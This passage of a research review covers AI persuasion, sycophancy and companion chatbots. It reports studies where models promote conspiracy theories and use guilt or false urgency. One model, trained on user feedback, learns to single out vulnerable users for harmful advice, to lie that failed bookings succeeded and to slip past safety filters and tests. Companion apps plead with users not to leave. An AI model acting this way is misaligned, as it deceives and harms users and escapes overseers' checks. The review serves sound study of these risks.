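| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

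Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively. Participants who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger and the AI as less adversarial than those who heard the case against it, and they came to trust AI more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI seemed more adversarial when it argued against a theory because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so it was also challenging their judgement.

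Average effects were similar in both directions, but in the first experiment large changes were more common among people who heard the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, though the other three companies had not. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because it then sometimes argued the other side. Some effect remained because a model can mislead people by carefully selecting true statements and leaving out the context, and fact-checkers would find little to correct.

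All the participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately, whereas people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never receive one.

Believing a theory is also different from sharing it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful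 about what they say in public because being wrong there can damage their reputation.

### Telling a model to manipulate

In all of these experiments, the models mostly supplied arguments. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics work better. They studied 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as stirring up guilt or inventing urgency. A second group talked with a model that had the same goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive people and said nothing about tactics. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

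Each participant either considered a public policy (such as letting the police use live facial recognition), divided a hypothetical sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They could then back up their choice with part of a small bonus, for instance by donating it to a campaign group. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

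| Outcome | Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model with a hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Finance was the only subject in which talking with the model clearly affected what people did with their money. In public policy, more people changed sides or agreed to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The health cards used as the control were also more convincing than the others, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. This made the model's effect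 in health look smaller, so the table is a poor guide to which subject people are most easily influenced on.

Indian participants also differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, they were more likely to commit money or take other action, although their existing views strengthened less. Most persuasion research has used American or British participants, and this result suggests that its findings may not apply elsewhere.

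In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate. The higher rate made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy or acted on their views.

One reason is that different tactics were linked to opposite results. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. Another reason is that a person who notices the pressure may push back. The tactics were also measured roughly, by a second language model that agreed with human judges only 57 per cent of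 the time on difficult examples, which would make any real relationship harder to detect.

Manipulation may still work in some cases. In the health conversations, 55 per cent of people changed sides with the manipulative model and 41 per cent with the other. In finance, the manipulative model was significantly better at strengthening views that people already held. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows which tactics, if any, made the difference in health and finance.

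### Persuasion guided by heart rate

A persuader can respond to more than a person's words, because watches, earbuds and headsets can record signs of arousal that people don't choose to share. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that secretly received such signals would be more persuasive. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

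Before participants knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Once they knew, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But the announcement always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or boredom could also have caused the change. Across all four conversations, people shifted at least one point towards the chatbot's view in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had the data and 12 of the 46 where it did not.

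It is unclear whether the signals themselves caused any of this. The model received instructions to work out the participant's state and choose a suitable tone only when it also received the signals. Those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive, for instance by making it sound more confident. With the signals and the instructions, 68 per cent of its replies contained a question, compared with 92 per cent without them.

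In a small preliminary test, judges saw signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotions in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, in 15 per cent when it had only the instruction, and in 3 per cent when it had only the data. The data therefore changed what the model wrote. But the model may have misread people's emotions, since a heart can speed up from anger, interest or climbing stairs. Researchers could test whether a person's own signals matter by keeping the instructions the same and giving the model someone else's heartbeat. If it persuaded people just as well, the real signals would be irrelevant.

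### Advertisers and teenagers' feelings

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported that Facebook executives in Australia had written, in a leaked document, that the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless", or needed a boost to their confidence. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements.

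Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, contradicted this in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless or helpless and shared that with advertisers. For example, she said, when a girl deleted a selfie, a beauty company could take it as a good moment to sell her something. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

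Both sides accept that Facebook staff analysed young people's emotions, but they disagree about whether advertisers could act on the results. Neither the leaked document nor the testimony shows how accurate the analysis was. Staff who want to sell advertising have a reason to exaggerate, and Kross and colleagues found that emotion words in Facebook posts were a poor guide to mood. But an advertiser needs far less accuracy than a doctor. If 10 per cent of teenagers feel low at a given moment, and a crude detector picks out a group in which 20 per cent do, most of that group would still be fine. But an advertisement shown to the group would reach twice as many teenagers who feel low as one shown to teenagers at random, for the same money.

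Finding people who feel worthless is also different from making them feel that way. An advertiser who waits for a bad moment exploits a mental state that already exists. This would count as manipulation if it works because the girl's judgement is weaker at that moment. It might also make her feel worse, for instance by confirming that she needs the product, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

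### Language models in romance scams

In a romance scam, a criminal spends weeks building a friendship or love affair by text message and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. The fraud depends on the victim's attachment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five scam victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficked and forced into the work by the gangs. In one division of about 300 workers in Myanmar, 87 per cent did nothing but find targets and win their trust by text. The researchers conclude that language models could take over most of that work, and report that the gangs already use them widely, including for translation.

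The researchers also tested whether a model could win people's trust as well as a human can. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a language model and a human, believing that both were people. The volunteers trusted the model more, according to standard questionnaires, and 46 per cent (roughly ten people) complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent (four people) for the human partner. The sample is very small, and doing a favour for a chat partner in a study is much less serious than handing over one's savings. Even so, the deception lasted seven days, while most persuasion experiments end within an hour.

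The models claimed to be human when asked, and commercial safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations. The filters look for threats, hate or explicit crime, but most messages in a romance scam are friendly. Ifländer and colleagues raise the same problem for emotional harm in general.

Romance scams are the clearest case of someone deliberately using conversation to change another person's feelings, over weeks and for profit. Gressel and colleagues describe lasting emotional trauma among victims. It is hard to tell how much of that trauma comes from the false relationship and how much from losing the money. No study has compared the victims of an AI with the victims of a human scammer.

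### From an opinion to a mood

The effects on beliefs look much larger than the effects on wellbeing, partly because both are expressed in standard deviations (SD). Costello and colleagues report a 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief as 1.19 SD, about twenty times the benefit of leaving Facebook. But they recruited people who were unsure, so the initial ratings were close together, with an SD of about 11 points. In a group that also included firm believers and firm sceptics, the SD might be 30 points, and the same rise would be 0.45 SD.

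Changes in opinion also seem to last longer than changes in mood. After someone has changed their mind about housing policy, weeks may pass before anything pushes them back, which helps explain why more than a third of the political effect lasted a month. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2024 in which talking with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for two months. Moods are more readily changed by sleep, work and other people. The extra anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X had apparently gone by the next day. To keep someone miserable, a persuader would probably have to return repeatedly, and the person would have to keep answering.

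There is even less evidence that someone could deliberately use AI to cause a disorder such as depression. No ethics committee would let researchers try to cause one, and the experiments on manipulation avoid even milder risks. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used invented funds and supplements, and they list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing.

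A false belief could still harm someone's mood for a long time. If a chatbot convinces a man that his wife is unfaithful, or that his neighbours are spying on him, he may stay anxious for as long as he believes it. To change how he feels, the persuader would need to change only what he believes, which models are good at. Experiments on conspiracy theories can't easily test this, because researchers have to correct the false claims before participants go home.

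Researchers can ethically test whether a chatbot can improve people's moods by instructing it to make them feel better and following them for months. If it succeeded, that would be weak evidence that a hostile version could make people feel worse, since the same models raised and lowered conspiracy belief by similar amounts. The evidence would be weak because people who want to feel better will cooperate with a chatbot that helps them, but they can stop using one that makes them miserable, unless they have come to depend on it.

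## What do chatbots learn when they are trained to please users?

A chatbot can learn to flatter or mislead people without being told to, if such replies score well in training. The most detailed demonstration of this used simulated users. Companies have also trained chatbots on feedback from real users, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version trained this way a few days after releasing it.

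### How feedback becomes training

Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning follows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards replies for being correct, helpful and safe, among other things, and for pleasing users.

People can't score every reply, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give. It may learn from paid raters' scores, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or behaviour such as whether the user wrote back. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

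As in a feed's ranking formula, the weight of each reward matters. Suppose a company adds a score for general quality to a score for pleasing the user:

total = quality + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

A user might show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 30 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 70 per cent chance. If the reward is quality plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up, the frank reply gets the higher reward when *w* is 0.25 (0.875 against 0.775), but the flattering reply does when *w* is 1 (1.3 against 1.1). Training favours flattery whenever *w* is above 0.5, even though the definition of quality stays the same. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

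### Companions tuned to keep people talking

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports live tests on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. A language model trained on novels wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model trained on earlier Chai conversations chose which one to send. This changed what users saw without retraining the language model.

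The researchers compared three reward models with a version that had none, using new users whom they followed for 30 days.

| The reward model chose replies likely to | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Satisfy users enough that they didn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

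These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13.

The replies that most prolonged conversations were only half as good at bringing people back as the ones users didn't reject. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for such a gap, since a long session can leave the user no better off. Irvine and colleagues treated both long conversations and return visits as signs of enjoyment, and did not measure mood or ask whether users wanted to spend that much time on the app. When they trained a reward model to predict the top star rating instead, conversations grew by only 1.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. But users gave 84 per cent of rated messages the top rating, so the ratings revealed little about which replies were better.

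### Singling out the users who can be exploited

Users who rate a model's replies reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to treat people differently according to what they would reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

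The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

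In the therapy scenario, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and rated the chatbot well when it supported them. Almost all of its replies were harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users and sometimes advising them on how to do it. In another scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

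Real people in therapy would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic mixture. They made 2 per cent of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The other 98 per cent were independent and rewarded responsible advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and advised everyone else sensibly. Because the two groups rewarded different advice, it could earn the highest score only by telling them apart. It also learned to do so when the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

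The researchers tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, where it accounted for up to three-quarters of the data. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model did better on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some scenarios, but in the therapy scenario the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking scenario, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

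Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Even if such a model gave every exploitable user a harmful reply, a test that sampled users at random would find harm in only 2 per cent of conversations. A test whose questions contained no signs of vulnerability might find none. When the researchers let the chatbot write private notes before replying, it almost always used them to justify the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the notes would not reliably have exposed the problem either.

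All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad advice. The results show that chatbots can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. Model size doesn't seem to explain the results, since harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

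### Does sycophancy start with feedback?

Later research suggests that much of ordinary sycophancy arises before models are trained on people's preferences, which complicates the usual explanation that human approval is to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of sycophancy on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, each model already scored at least 92 per cent as high for sycophancy as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

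*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues, by contrast, that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences, and proposes a theory of how flaws in human feedback could cause this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

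These findings are compatible, because people's preferences may reward agreement but have little effect on a model that already agrees most of the time. Preferences could also have shaped the earlier stage, since some example answers come from older models that developers had trained on human approval. Yang and colleagues' models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, not from the reactions of the people they were talking to, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained on users' own reactions would single out vulnerable users.

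### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

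The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company made this diagnosis within days and did not base it on an experiment that removed one change at a time.

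The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

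By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said the A/B test had shown that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. By then, the company treated the share of people returning daily or weekly as an important measure. Choosing between finished versions based on such results can favour flattery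 even if return visits play no part in training, much as Krueger and colleagues suggested that selection could favour recommenders that change their users.

The complaints that followed are consistent with the test's results, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Restoring the previous version didn't remove the problem, because that version was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

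GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But according to the employees, people had also returned more often to the version that OpenAI withdrew.

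### Making it harder to say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

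On average, 37.4 per cent of the replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, and hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

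These rates don't show whether anyone intended the manipulation or it came from training. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be. Chai, the app with published work on tuning for retention, had the lowest rate of the five, but the audit took place at least two years after that work appeared.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person one of six replies to the goodbye and recorded how long the person stayed.

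| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics worked, but the most common one in the apps added less than half a minute to the chat. The experiment also covered only one goodbye, in a chat that people were paid to join, so it can't show whether such tactics increase use over months.

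Participants stayed because hints at something more made them curious, or because some of the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company would not detect these reactions if it measured only the extra minutes people spent chatting.

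### Why people like being told they are right

Asking people whether they enjoyed a conversation might expose manipulative goodbyes, but it would reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

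Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

On a seven-point scale, people who talked with the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more convinced they were right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute. Telling those participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on them.

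The study compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral adviser, so the approving version may have made people more self-righteous, or the disapproving one may have made them doubt themselves. Some of them may also have been in the right. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised.

Participants still preferred the approving advice. Across the experiments they rated its quality 9 to 15 per cent higher, and in the live conversations they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people want to see themselves as good, and that approval lets them do so without changing anything. Many also mistook approval for a fair outside opinion, calling the advice objective or unbiased about as often when it approved of them as when it did not. Approving replies were also less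 likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had less reason to notice what the advice left out.

A thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation would therefore be sincere, but it would teach the chatbot to do the same again. Only the user can rate the conversation, so the feedback would not include the view of the person who never received an apology.

### How models scored in 2026

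The finished versions of Yang and colleagues' three small models were still highly sycophantic. They abandoned a correct answer 43 to 68 per cent of the time when a user pushed back. When choosing between two positions, they picked the one that matched the user's stated views 92 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

In a test of whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, larger commercial models did better at some companies and worse at others. Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other support. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four adults, including a recently widowed retiree and a student living alone. Each conversation began with an ordinary request. In most conversations, over up to 12 turns, the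 user then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, relied on it in place of other people, or did all three.

A language model scored every reply from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the reply kept a boundary, 1 meant it was neutral and 3 meant it actively encouraged the user. The table gives the average scores for the eight models, all of which were free to use in April 2026.

| Model | Encouraging reliance | Overall score |
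|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These averages include conversations in which the user never became attached, and they do not show how replies changed over time. When users pressed in all three ways at once, Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user to come to it first because that would take less time than "chasing opinions".

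Claude Sonnet 4 also gave these scores, and it might have favoured Claude models. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst was 2.4-fold instead of 7.1-fold. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences. The judges' results also differed on whether pressure had made some models worse at all, and no human rated the conversations.

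Singh and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a user who is becoming attached. They did not test whether chatbots start such relationships themselves, and they included no companion apps, so a chatbot could score well and still plead with users not to leave. Large and small models from the same company generally scored alike, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that post-training matters more than size. If so, companies could reduce the problem without making their models less capable. However, the study covered only four companies, too few to separate the effect of post-training from other differences between them.

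## Do chatbots make their users better or worse off?

In trials lasting a few weeks, chatting with a general-purpose or companion chatbot has made little difference to most adults' loneliness or wellbeing. Chatbots built to deliver therapy reduce symptoms of depression a little, at least for a month or two. Some people have become deluded or suicidal during long conversations with a chatbot, but the trials are far too small to show how often the chatbot was the cause.

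### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation. Some people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, some got impersonal ones, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about anything. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

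The first results were mixed. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reported that voice was associated with better outcomes than text when used briefly, but worse outcomes when used for a long time each day. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, while impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence, especially among heavy users. An engaging voice did no more harm than a neutral one.

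A different version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the experimental conditions. That conclusion is safer because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. A finding that voice helps light users and hurts heavy ones therefore compares groups that participants sorted themselves into.

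The same problem affects the trial's best-known result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up worse off. Long sessions may have made them lonely, or people having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more. OpenAI and MIT acknowledge that this part of the study can't establish causes. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was good or bad for people overall.

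Averages could also hide an effect on a few users. In a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that the vast majority contained no signs of emotional engagement, and that frequent emotional use was limited to a small group even among heavy users of voice mode. If 5 per cent of the people in a trial became 0.5 SD lonelier and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.025 SD, far too little for a trial of 981 people to detect.

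### Word games, strangers and diaries

Other trials compared a companion with a non-AI activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

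Chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support than word-game players after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano say this may be cause for concern, yet the people who saw Replika as most humanlike were the most likely to call its influence helpful, and they scored no differently from others on the social health scale.

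Texting another person may ease loneliness more than chatting with a chatbot does. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did, although students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing.

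Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else, and a chatbot doesn't need looking after. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out two simpler possible explanations: the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A new student who texts a classmate may also make a friend, an opportunity that an elderly person who rarely leaves home may not have.

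De Freitas's own experiments are more favourable to companions. One experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes with a warm companion called Jessie, an unemotional assistant or a more restricted chatbot. De Freitas reports that the companion relieved loneliness more than the assistant, a journal or YouTube, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief returned with each conversation over a week of daily use but did not build up. This fits the Vancouver trial better than the papers' titles suggest, since students there also felt better straight after talking to Sam but were no less lonely two weeks later.

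### Making a model friendlier by degrees

The largest trial varied how hard a chatbot tried to be a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked with a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship. They then shifted the model along it:

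new internal state = old internal state + *λ* × relationship-seeking direction

The model joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself at *λ* = 1, and was cold and formal at *λ* = −1. The study randomly assigned participants to one of five *λ* settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of past chats. The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (*λ* above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones.

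| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| The same, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
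| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Friendliness made people like the model more, miss it more and want more of it, but had no detectable effect on their mental health. The intervals rule out all but very small effects. Most of these feelings towards the model peaked at a friendliness level of about *λ* = 0.5, and models friendlier than that put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a level of about 0.28.

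Kirk and colleagues also found that people who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 SD, the same size as the benefit of leaving Facebook for several weeks. But talking about feelings may not have caused any harm, because the emotional group's health was similar to that of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, while the political group's was better. That comparison wasn't randomised, and it isn't clear why discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

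### Chatbots that deliver therapy

Some chatbots help their users. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes a pooled analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) and of anxiety by 0.19 SD, mostly within four to eight weeks. Psychological treatments improve wellbeing by about as much (0.27 SD), though wellbeing and symptoms of depression are different measures. Several of the studies compared the chatbot with a waiting list or no treatment, which may exaggerate the benefit, because people who know they are still waiting for help have little reason to report feeling better.

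Most therapy chatbots draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question gloomy thoughts and plan activities that lift their mood. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and reports consistent short-term falls in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became about 0.44 standard deviations less depressed than students given only information, but the two groups did not differ in anxiety.

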